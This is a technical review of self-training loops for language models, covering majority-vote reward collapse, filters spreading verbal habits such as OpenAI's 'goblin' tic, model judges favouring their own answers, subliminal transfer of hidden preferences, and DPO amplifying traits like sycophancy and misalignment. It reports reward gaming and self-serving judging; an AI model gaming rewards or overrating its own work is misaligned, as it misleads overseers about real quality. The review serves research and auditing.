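In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on 7,500 problems from MATH. By the last 50 steps, nearly all the model's outputs gave the answer "1". Accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems for which "1" is correct. The training reward, which gave one point for agreeing with the majority and one for a readable answer, had risen from 1.354 to 1.996.

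Ye and colleagues explain this through a shared bias much like the one in the theory. The score the model gives each possible answer includes a term that is the same for every problem. When "1" wins a vote, training raises the term for "1", which makes "1" more likely on other problems and helps it win more votes. Once every sample agrees, the model stops changing.

Most of the damage was in the few tokens that state the answer. In one trace, the model correctly finds that a curve has vertical asymptotes at x = −2/3 and x = −1, adds them to get −5/3, and then gives its answer as 1. The reasoning tokens drifted much less from the starting model than the answer tokens did. When the researchers stopped the reward from updating the answer tokens, the collapse did not occur.

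This result weakens the case for using overall drift as a safety measure, an approach that He and colleagues' explanation might suggest. A trace can contain hundreds of reasoning tokens and only one or two answer tokens, so the average drift can stay low even when the answers change completely.

The experiment supports the idea of a shared bias but doesn't test the critical number, because the researchers didn't compare training sets of different sizes. They also tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, whose accuracy took longer to decline. It rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes.

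### A small target set or a large training set

In a large training set, the other problems can outweigh a wrong majority vote on any one problem, an advantage that the theory of collapse leaves out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* examines 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong in the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. The combined update from the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. This is possible because each problem contributes under 1% of the change in its own output at the batch sizes measured.

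Adding problems helps with errors specific to individual problems, but not with a bias shared across them, such as a preference for short answers or for the number 1. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the true rewards at random, the direction of the average update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share using a rule based on response length for all problems, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

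**For a small, fixed set of problems** that the model needs to solve, such as a few dozen competition questions, majority-vote training is a reasonable choice if most of the starting model's majority answers are right, which can be checked on a labelled sample. Keeping the starting model is also useful, because training can make the model stop solving some problems with little change in average accuracy. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on benchmark problems with majority voting, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 6.9% to 6.7%, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 7 to 2, out of 30.

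**If the goal is a generally better model**, training on thousands of varied problems helps, but a long run with majority voting as the only reward is risky. Rewards based on known correct answers or an outside check are much safer. Without either, the evidence supports a short run at most, because accuracy often rises before it falls.

Splitting a large set into small chunks might combine the advantages of large and small sets. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* suggests this, as well as training first on problems where the model is already confident, but it tests neither idea. If training on each chunk continues from the previous chunk's weights, a shared bias could carry over and keep growing. Starting every chunk from the original model avoids this, but it produces many separate models instead of one better model. The problems where the model is confident also include some that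 it gets wrong.

The 128-problem figure isn't a general safety limit. Zuo and colleagues got a large gain by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems of MATH-500, although 512 problems from DAPO-17k were too many for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The number of problems therefore can't be the only thing that matters. The two runs also differed in the model, the difficulty of the problems and the training settings. Initial confidence is one plausible reason for the different results, because a specialised model is likely to be surer of its answers to easier problems.

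Results on small models also don't show whether the limit rises or falls as models grow. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B in He and colleagues' experiments, while the 14-billion-parameter model in Ye and colleagues' experiment declined slowly. For a different model, the safest approach is to repeat a small version of the experiment on problem-set size, using the intended kind of problem and true answers for a sample of the problems. With 32 problems per step and 8 traces per problem, 600-step runs on sets of 32, 128 and 512 problems would take about 461,000 traces in total.

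## Checking the kept traces for the model's own style

An answer filter checks only the end of a trace, but the model trains on the whole trace, including its wording, layout and length. Even a trace with sound reasoning and the right answer can pass on small habits, such as the phrase "The answer must be" in STaR.

Most of these habits are harmless on their own. But a habit that spreads can displace other ways of writing out a solution, and its spread may mean that the filter selects for something besides correctness.

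### How a filter spreads a habit

Suppose a verbal habit appears in 30% of a model's traces. Traces with the habit are correct 60% of the time, and traces without it 50%. Of 1,000 traces, 300 have the habit, and 180 of those pass the filter. Of the other 700, 350 pass. The habit's share of the kept traces is 180/530, or 34%.

Filtering multiplies the odds that a trace shows the habit by the pass rate of traces with the habit divided by the pass rate of traces without it, here 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If training copies the kept data exactly and both pass rates stay the same, each further round multiplies the odds by 1.2 again.

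| Rounds | Traces with the habit | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 34% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 52% | 55.2% |
| 10 | 73% | 57.3% |
| 20 | 94% | 59.4% |

After five rounds, the habit's share has risen by 22 points and accuracy by only 2, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much the writing has changed.

If traces with and without the habit are equally accurate, the ratio is 1 and the expected share stays at 30%. With 1,000 kept traces per round, chance typically shifts the actual share by about 1.5 percentage points in one round and about 3 points over five rounds.

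A habit can be more common in correct traces because it helps, as checking a result might, or because it is more common on easy problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% accuracy, and half are hard, with 20%. The habit appears in 40% of traces on easy problems and 20% on hard ones, and makes no difference to accuracy on either. The share of traces with the habit still rises from 30% before filtering to 36% in the kept set, because most kept traces come from easy problems. Keeping the same number of traces for every problem would return the share to 30%.

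### Formats that took over

Real training doesn't copy its data exactly, so the arithmetic needs an experimental check. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, which let them control the styles each model had seen. The training text included up to three sets of worked mathematics solutions, two in different code formats and one in ordinary prose. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers.

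The models soon wrote almost entirely in one format, whatever the mixture. This was usually the format in which the starting model was most accurate, as expected from the arithmetic. In one run, a format that made up 28% of the outputs at the start replaced one that made up 62%.

In another run with similar starting shares, the less accurate format became dominant and the model ended up with lower accuracy. That model had been trained on twice as much of the dominant format before reinforcement learning. Starting accuracy alone therefore can't predict which style will spread.

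Training also changed details that cannot affect an answer. One model had learned from a single code format that allowed two kinds of quotation mark around descriptive notes, but it settled on one kind during reinforcement learning.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the prose solutions, with about the same accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also tried a loop like STaR's, which restarts from the original model each round. The formats shifted only mildly, which they attribute to the restarts, but accuracy also improved less than with reinforcement learning. Arithmetic supports their explanation, since the habit's share levels off at about 34% if training after each restart moves it only halfway from its original 30% to its share of the kept data.

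A pattern can also grow because it suits the problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on 50–50, 75–25 and 90–10 mixtures of two kinds of problem. The share of one reasoning style came to match the share of the problems it suited, and accuracy was nearly perfect. A loop that changes its mix of problems from round to round can therefore change the model's visible style even if the filter is unbiased.

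### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a habit spreading in a production model. OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, a habit that began with a reward for personality rather than with a reasoning filter.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. User complaints that the model was overfamiliar led to a check of its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

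The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs containing either word higher. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

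OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model learned a general habit. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

Reusing the model's outputs could then reinforce the habit. Some rewarded outputs contained creature words, the model began using those words more often, and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase came from this reuse and how much from the reward itself.

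OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions. Removing a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it, or remove its effects from the data that earlier models wrote.

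### Does a trace suit one model family?

There is good evidence that filtering can concentrate a style, but much weaker evidence that traces suit a particular network architecture. Most comparisons are between model families, which usually differ in training data as well as architecture.

Training seems more likely than architecture to make models overuse certain words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that architecture was responsible for models' overuse of words such as "delve". Their results were consistent with training on human preferences playing a role, but they left the question open.

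*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most direct comparisons of model families. Eleven teacher models each wrote traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and five student models trained separately on each teacher's traces. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for some of the teacher-student pairs.

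| Traces from | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 52.0% | 26.5% |
| Nemotron-Super, built on Llama | 48.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.7% | 17.9% |

Both students did better with Qwen's traces than with Nemotron's, the Llama student by 2.8 points and the Qwen student by 3.7. If traces suited their own family, the Llama student should have done better with Nemotron's.

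Most students did poorly when trained on traces from GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar reasoning patterns are harder to learn, but none of the students was a GPT-OSS model, so the traces may have been poor training data for any family. The researchers found no simple rule for pairing teachers with students by size or family. Since the teachers differed in accuracy as well as style, a cleaner test would filter every set of traces the same way and keep the same problems in each.

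Other studies found some advantage for same-family traces. In *CompassOPD* (2026), a Qwen3 model kept improving when its teacher, a larger Qwen3 model, scored its outputs word by word, but soon levelled off with a Qwen3.5 teacher. Both teachers came from the same developer, and the student had extra training before it worked with the Qwen3.5 teacher, so the difference may have little to do with architecture. In *CoT-X* (2025), one model received another's traces at answering time, without training. This worked across families, but it worked better within a family.

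*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the same answers but different reasoning traces. The answers came from 5,000 examples of coding work by Anthropic's Fable 5. The first copy trained on Fable 5's own traces, and the second on traces that a Qwen model wrote, in the Qwen family's style, to lead to those answers. The second copy scored higher on two coding benchmarks, with 68.3% compared with 64.6% on HumanEval+, and 59.5% compared with 52.4% on MBPP+.

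The result is suggestive, but it comes from one run of each kind. The first copy's HumanEval+ score also fell to 33.5% during training before it recovered, which makes the final gap of 3.7 points hard to interpret. Genuine Qwen traces did much worse when Wang paired them with Qwen's own answers, scoring 47.0% and 24.6%, so a familiar style was not enough for a good score.

Whether two models are the same seems to matter more than whether they share an architecture. In subliminal learning, a model with a preference (for example, a favourite animal) writes unrelated text such as lists of numbers. Another model trained on that text can pick up the preference, even after a filter has removed every mention of the animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured this effect in small models from the Pythia and OLMo families.

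| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is the increase in the probability that the model names the animal. The preference passed between two separately trained Pythia models about as weakly as it did between models with different architectures, even though the two Pythia models share an architecture. A self-training loop resembles the case in the first row, because the model trains on text written by itself or a closely related model.

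*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that such traits mostly fade or hold steady over repeated rounds when no filter favours them.

### Model judges and their own answers

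An answer filter can miss flawed reasoning, so some loops have a language model judge the whole trace. This gives style another way to affect selection. In the earlier example, suppose a judge then approves 80% of the correct traces with the habit and 60% of those without it. The odds that a trace has the habit grow by a factor of 1.6 per round instead of 1.2, and after five rounds 82% of traces have it instead of 52%.

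Early evidence suggested that models favour text they recognise as their own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries by models and by people. The models tended to favour their own, and GPT-4 could tell its summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better or worse, the models' preference for that text rose or fell roughly linearly with recognition.

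The more recent *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the measured self-preference to poor judgement. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it badly. The study therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, authorship doesn't explain the preference. This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in reruns of four earlier studies. In the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries less often than inferior summaries by other models.

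Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On MATH-500, only 2 of 11 models still showed a statistically clear preference, though there were few wrong answers to test.

A judge that approves wrong traces harms a self-training loop, whether it does so because it recognises its own style or because it can't solve the problem. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Hiding the author can help in the first case, but the second calls for a more capable judge.

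Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested whether rewriting responses reduces self-preference. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its responses to general instructions against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it chose its own 18.7 percentage points more often than a panel of other models did. After a third model rewrote both sets of responses in the same lively style, the gap fell to 7.2 points. For the larger model as judge, it fell from 3.3 points to 1.4.

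Rewriting reduced the preference but did not remove it. The remainder could come from the content of the responses, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or from weak judging. Roytburg and colleagues' control removed about 79% of the measured preference on the same kind of task.

The choice of rewriter matters too. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), a separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. But when the judge paraphrased the competing answer, so that both were in its style, it favoured its own wrong answers more. The researchers suggest that once the style was the same, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Paraphrasing therefore can't correct an error that the judge and the generating model share.

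The candidates in a loop may all come from one model. The judge then has no outside answers to underrate, but it can still overrate every candidate. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models revise their own work up to ten times, without retraining, and keep a revision only if they scored it higher than the last version. On a sample of translations, GPT-4 overrated its first attempts by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale and its final versions by 14.6, while a human rater found no measurable improvement. The overrating also grew on mathematics problems. Part of this growth would occur with any unreliable judge, because keeping the highest-scoring version tends to select versions whose scores are too high.

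### Auditing the kept traces

An audit of the training loop can combine four checks. The first two test for a change in style, and the other two limit how much style affects a model judge.

**Compare word and format frequencies across rounds.** This needs a fixed set of problems outside the training set, which the starting model and each later model answer with the same settings. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the text needs at that point, and warns that raw frequency isn't enough to identify one. The starting model's answers provide the necessary baseline. Useful counts include:

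- the share of traces that contain each word or short phrase;
- the most common opening and closing sentences;
- the use of headings, lists, code and equations;
- the length of correct and incorrect traces, counted separately.

Counting every word is safer than counting only those already under suspicion. OpenAI's first check included goblins only because one researcher had noticed them. Counting numbers is also worthwhile, because when Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, these still passed on 40% to 92% of the hidden preference in Pythia models. Among thousands of words, some will become more common by chance, so any increase needs confirming on a second set of problems.

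The sample also has to be large enough to detect a change. With 200 problems and eight traces each, a share of 30% has a standard error of 1.1 points if all the traces are independent. If the eight traces for each problem are nearly identical, the standard error is 3.2 points. With that larger error, a rise to 34% after one round could go unnoticed, but a rise to 52% after five would be obvious.

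Once a habit has become more common, the next step is to check whether the filter favours it. OpenAI's comparison of outputs for the same task can be adapted to compare the pass rates of traces with and without the habit on each problem. Equal rates suggest that the increase comes from the mix of problems, chance or the training itself. If traces with the habit pass more often, the habit may still be worth keeping. Asking the model to solve some problems without it will show whether accuracy falls.

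**Compare the likelihood of the traces under different models.** The usual measure is perplexity. For a trace of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p(token | question and earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 2 means that the probabilities the model gave the tokens have a geometric mean of one half. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

Two fixed models, the starting model and one from another family, should score the traces from every round. If the traces become more predictable only to the starting model, the loop is probably strengthening that model's style. If they become more predictable to both, they may just be plainer or more repetitive. Model families split text into tokens differently, so comparisons between the two models should use the total log-probability divided by the number of characters.

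Perplexity doesn't reliably identify the author, though. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, traces by Mistral's Magistral-Small were more predictable to Qwen-2.5-7B than traces by Qwen-3-8B were. The most predictable traces also aren't the most useful for training. Yang and colleagues predicted a student model's results better with the rank-surprisal ratio, which divides the total rank of a trace's tokens by their total surprisal (−ln p). A token's rank is its place in the model's list of likely next tokens. The ratio is low when the model is unlikely to write the text but its tokens still rank near the top of that list. Across the five students, the ratio's rank correlation with the results averaged 0.86 in absolute value. But the ratio measures how useful a trace is for training, not whose style it has.

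Self-aligned perplexity, described in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025), comes closer to measuring style. The method first has the model answer a different question, then puts that answer in the prompt as an example of the model's style and measures the perplexity of the candidate text. Text that departs from the example becomes less predictable, which raises its perplexity.

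They designed the measure to choose training data. In one test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two sets of GSM8K solutions by other models:

| Solutions | Accuracy after training | Ordinary perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| step by step | 62.7% | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Claude's direct answers | 59.2% | 1.96 | 2.45 |

Ordinary perplexity ranked the worse set above the better one, while self-aligned perplexity ranked them correctly. Across all their tasks, choosing data by self-aligned perplexity beat the average method by 1.2 points and the best single method by 0.7. Ren and colleagues treat closeness to the model's own style as an advantage because such data is easier to learn from, but in an audit it can be a warning. If self-aligned perplexity keeps falling while the scoring model and its examples stay fixed, the traces are moving towards the starting model's style.

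A model can also estimate whether a trace comes from a given family. In *TraceForge*, Wang asked a GPT-6.1 model how likely each trace was to be genuine Qwen reasoning. Genuine traces averaged 0.66. Imitations scored 0.54 at first, 0.68 after further training, and 0.82 when a separate critic model chose the best of four. Since imitations can outscore genuine traces, a high score doesn't prove where a trace came from. The increase from 0.68 to 0.82 also shows how strongly one selection step can concentrate a style without further training. An audit should therefore compare each round's score with that of the starting model's unfiltered traces.

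The judge should come from a different model family than the generating model, because it is then less likely to share that model's habits and errors, though it will have preferences of its own. It can be tested on a small set of problems with known answers, which should include wrong traces from both the generating model and other models. If the judge approves both kinds of wrong trace equally often, the problem is poor accuracy rather than a bias toward the generating model. If the judge compares pairs, it should see each pair in both orders.

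A model other than the judge and the generating model should first rewrite every candidate trace in the same plain style, without correcting anything. Comparing the equations and final answers before and after will catch some errors that the rewrite accidentally corrected. The judge then scores the rewritten traces.

The loop can still train on the original traces that the judge approved. The generating model's style remains in those traces, but it had less influence on which ones the judge chose. Training on the paraphrases instead replaces much of that style with the paraphraser's, so the word counts would need repeating on the paraphrased text.

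## Choosing which weights to retrain and with what objective

Once the filter has chosen a round's traces, the loop can either restart by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the starting model on them or continue training from the latest weights.

When each round restarts from the original weights, whatever the latest model has learned is lost unless it shows up in the reasoning traces, because only that text carries over. Continuing from the latest weights keeps earlier changes until later training reverses them, even if no trace reveals them. STaR restarts, while reinforcement learning usually continues, because a round may be a single small step and restarting after each one would discard almost everything the model had learned.

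The training objective also affects how far the model drifts. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the kept traces, so it changes the model little once the model already writes similar ones. Preference training, such as DPO, pushes the model away from rejected outputs as well as towards preferred ones, so the model's outputs can become more extreme than any example in the training data.

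### A loop that restarts and still improves

Restarting still allows improvement over several rounds, because the traces can get better. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge which of two responses to an instruction is better. They needed pairs with a known winner but had no human preferences to train on. For each of 20,582 instructions, they had a model write one response to the instruction and one to a slightly altered version of it. They counted the second response as the loser, even if it was well written, because it answered the wrong question.

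For each pair, the researchers generated 15 traces with the current judge and kept one whose verdict matched the intended winner. They then fine-tuned the original Llama model on the kept traces and used the resulting judge to generate the next batch.

| Round | Score on RewardBench | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 |
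| 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 |

The first round brought the largest gain, but its traces came from a different model, Mixtral. Training on the judge's own traces then raised the score from 83.9 to 88.3, mostly in the next two rounds. Agreement with people on the second benchmark hardly changed after round 1. So a model can improve steadily with restarts, but in this case the improvement soon levelled off.

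### Drift towards the learner's prior

The theory of iterated learning comes from research on language. Each learner studies examples from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain leads if every learner follows Bayes' rule.

Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. A hypothesis could be a whole language or, in a self-training loop, a way of setting out solutions. Data d changes the prior into the posterior,

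P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).

The learner then samples a hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, along the chain, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches the prior probability P(h), whatever the first learner believed.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the chance of holding each hypothesis already equals its prior. Data then appears with exactly the probabilities P(d) that a learner expects in advance, and averaging the posterior over that data gives back the prior:

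sum over d of P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h).

A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. A standard theorem about random processes shows that it will reach the prior from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't move in a fixed cycle.

For example, suppose a model can write solutions in layout A or layout B, and its prior probability for A is 70%. Each learner trains on one solution, and 10% of solutions look like the layout their author doesn't use.

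| Rounds | Chance of A if the first learner used B | Chance of A if the first learner used A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 88% |
| 2 | 45% | 81% |
| 5 | 65% | 72% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

After ten rounds, the first learner's layout has almost no influence. The drift also occurs in people. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment in which someone saw 20 points scattered around a descending line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine repetitions, the points followed an ascending line. *Iterated Learning* (Kalish and colleagues, 2007) also confirms the predicted drift with human participants.

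The theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior. Restarting from the same weights each round roughly satisfies this, but continuing from the latest weights doesn't, because each learner then has a different starting point. The theorem also assumes that learners know how a hypothesis produces data, that the data passes between them unfiltered, and that the amount of data stays the same each round. Chazelle and Wang prove that a chain can preserve its first hypothesis indefinitely if the number of examples instead grows with the logarithm of the round number. By their formula, B in the layout example has at least a 95% chance of surviving if learners see about 31 solutions in round 1, 45 in round 10 and 60 in round 100.

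For a 70% preference for A to stay at 70%, the learner must also sample from the posterior. If it always picks the most probable hypothesis instead, the outcome depends on how noisy the data are. With 10% noise, it picks whichever layout it saw, and A's long-run share is 50%. With 35% noise, it picks A whatever it saw, so A's share rises to 100%.

### Applying the theory to language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply iterated learning to language models that learn from one another's outputs. They conclude that when each learner picks the most probable hypothesis and a filter can rule some hypotheses out, the chain settles on a single hypothesis, typically the one with the highest prior among those that pass the filter. In a reasoning loop filtered by an answer key, several styles of reasoning would pass, but the model would typically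 end up using only the one it was most likely to use at the start.

Ren, Guo and colleagues describe this amplification as guaranteed, but the layout example with 10% noise is an exception, since a learner that picks the most probable layout keeps switching between A and B. Amplification must therefore depend on how much data each learner receives and how noisy that data is. They also point out that amplification can be useful. If a good hypothesis starts only slightly ahead of a bad one, repeated rounds can make the model choose the good one reliably. However, a second good hypothesis would disappear along with the bad one.

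Their theory applies most directly to models that learn from examples in the prompt, and they tested it on such a task, where models inferred and passed on rules about which objects switch on a light. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested iterated learning with fine-tuning instead. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds, restarting from the original model each time so that every learner would have the same prior. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages of general text.

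They compared three filters, which kept everything, a random 70%, or the best 70% according to a larger model that scored each passage on tasks such as answering questions about it. The table gives two of their measures for Llama. Compositionality measures how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Regularity is the share of regular forms in a set of English verbs, which rises when a model writes "wringed" instead of "wrung".

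| Measure | Start | Round 3, no filter | Round 10, no filter | Round 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Regularity | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Without a filter, the text became more systematic before it deteriorated. The quality filter preserved compositionality and slowed, but did not stop, the loss of irregular verbs. Random filtering made no clear difference, so the benefit came from which passages were kept, not from keeping fewer. A chain that began with artificially regular text ended with nearly the same compositionality as one that began with natural text (0.33 and 0.31, respectively). The theory predicts this if both chains are moving towards the same prior.

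The steady rise in regularity also shows that a tendency can grow even when the loop restarts and no explicit filter favours it. However, the models generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, which both favour common forms over rare ones. Lower temperatures made compositionality peak and decline sooner, so the sampling settings explain at least the speed of the change.

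### Removing noise and losing signal

Restarts can also improve a model without any filter, because the new model doesn't copy some of the old model's errors. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, a new model learns from scratch from the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs.

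When the model has more parameters than training examples, each new fit reproduces only part of the old one. The part it loses contains both noise and signal, the real pattern that the model should learn. If p is the number of parameters and n the number of examples, let τ = p/n − 1. In the simplest case, the signal lies along one direction in which the inputs vary s times as much as in any other. After t rounds, the share of the signal that remains is

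(s / (s + τ))^(t+1).

The noise shrinks by a factor of about 1 + τ per round, so when s is large, it disappears much faster than the signal. The table applies the formulas to a case with twice as many parameters as examples (so τ = 1), s = 25, a signal of size 1 and a noise variance of 4. Round 0 is the fit to the original labels.

| Round | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total error |
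|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The first three rounds help, and the later ones undo most of the gain. Weak signals fade first. After three rounds, 85% of this signal remains, but only 20% of a signal with s = 2 would. If the process continues forever, the model ends up predicting zero for everything, which is also what this fitting method would give with no data. This resembles the drift to the prior in iterated learning.

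If there are at least as many examples as parameters, each fit reproduces the previous one exactly, so nothing is lost. Continuing from the latest weights would also change nothing, because the model already fits its own predictions exactly.

The theory assumes random inputs and no filter, so it can't predict how many rounds will help a language model. But Wu, Yang and Sun found the same fall and rise in error when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, first on moderately noisy labels and then on its own. When the starting labels were much noisier, the improvement lasted longer.

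### Seven traits and three ways of training

The most direct comparison of restarting and continuing is *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models a trait by training them on a small seed dataset, then trained each new model on the outputs of the one before. They studied seven traits:

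- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone;
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism;
- hopelessness;
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise;
- misanthropy;
- misalignment, in the form of risky financial advice;
- pessimism about the shares of the chip company NVIDIA.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, giving up to 100 points each for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's. This rule counts temporary spikes as amplification, but it misses growth of less than 15 points and can't detect growth in a model that starts above 85.

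**Fine-tuning on chat answers** rarely amplified a trait, and small changes to the set-up could reverse the result. The "lucky" trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but fell almost to zero by round 6 with 26 seed examples. Larger datasets preserved traits better. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the "bliss" trait stayed roughly constant, and in longer runs with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

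When Roe and colleagues repeated the cases of amplification with new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained it. Chance in the later rounds therefore can't fully explain the amplification. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs that reused the same seeded model, so a trait seems to grow fairly reliably from some seeded models. Adding two seed examples could greatly change how strongly the seeded model showed a trait, which helps explain why such models were hard to recreate.

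**Fine-tuning on documents** gave similar results. These models, trained mainly to continue text, wrote free-form documents instead of answers. Of 270 runs, 12 (4.4%) showed amplification: five of bliss, five of pessimism about NVIDIA and two of misalignment. Some of these cases were more robust than those with chat answers and recurred with other batch sizes or learning rates.

**Preference training** with DPO, by contrast, amplified traits across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the latest weights. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, before it had the trait. Growth was strong for bliss and "lucky", moderate for misanthropy and very small for misalignment. When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth almost vanished. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large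 dataset in each round, and even then trait scores stopped rising after the second round.

Roe and colleagues also ran the imitation experiments without restarts, so their results cover all four combinations of objective and weights:

| Objective | Restart each round | Continue from the latest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | traits mostly persisted or faded | no amplification with documents, and little difference from restarting in a test of hopelessness with chat answers |
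| Preference training | almost no growth | growth in most settings |

Carrying the weights forward wasn't enough to amplify a trait, and neither was a repeated preference. Reliable growth required both.

### Why the combination compounds

Let g be the latest model's log-odds of showing the trait minus the initial model's. DPO trains a model on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers come from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so their log-odds of showing the trait differ by g. One round of training therefore adds k·g to the log-odds of the model being trained, where k depends on the settings and the amount of training.

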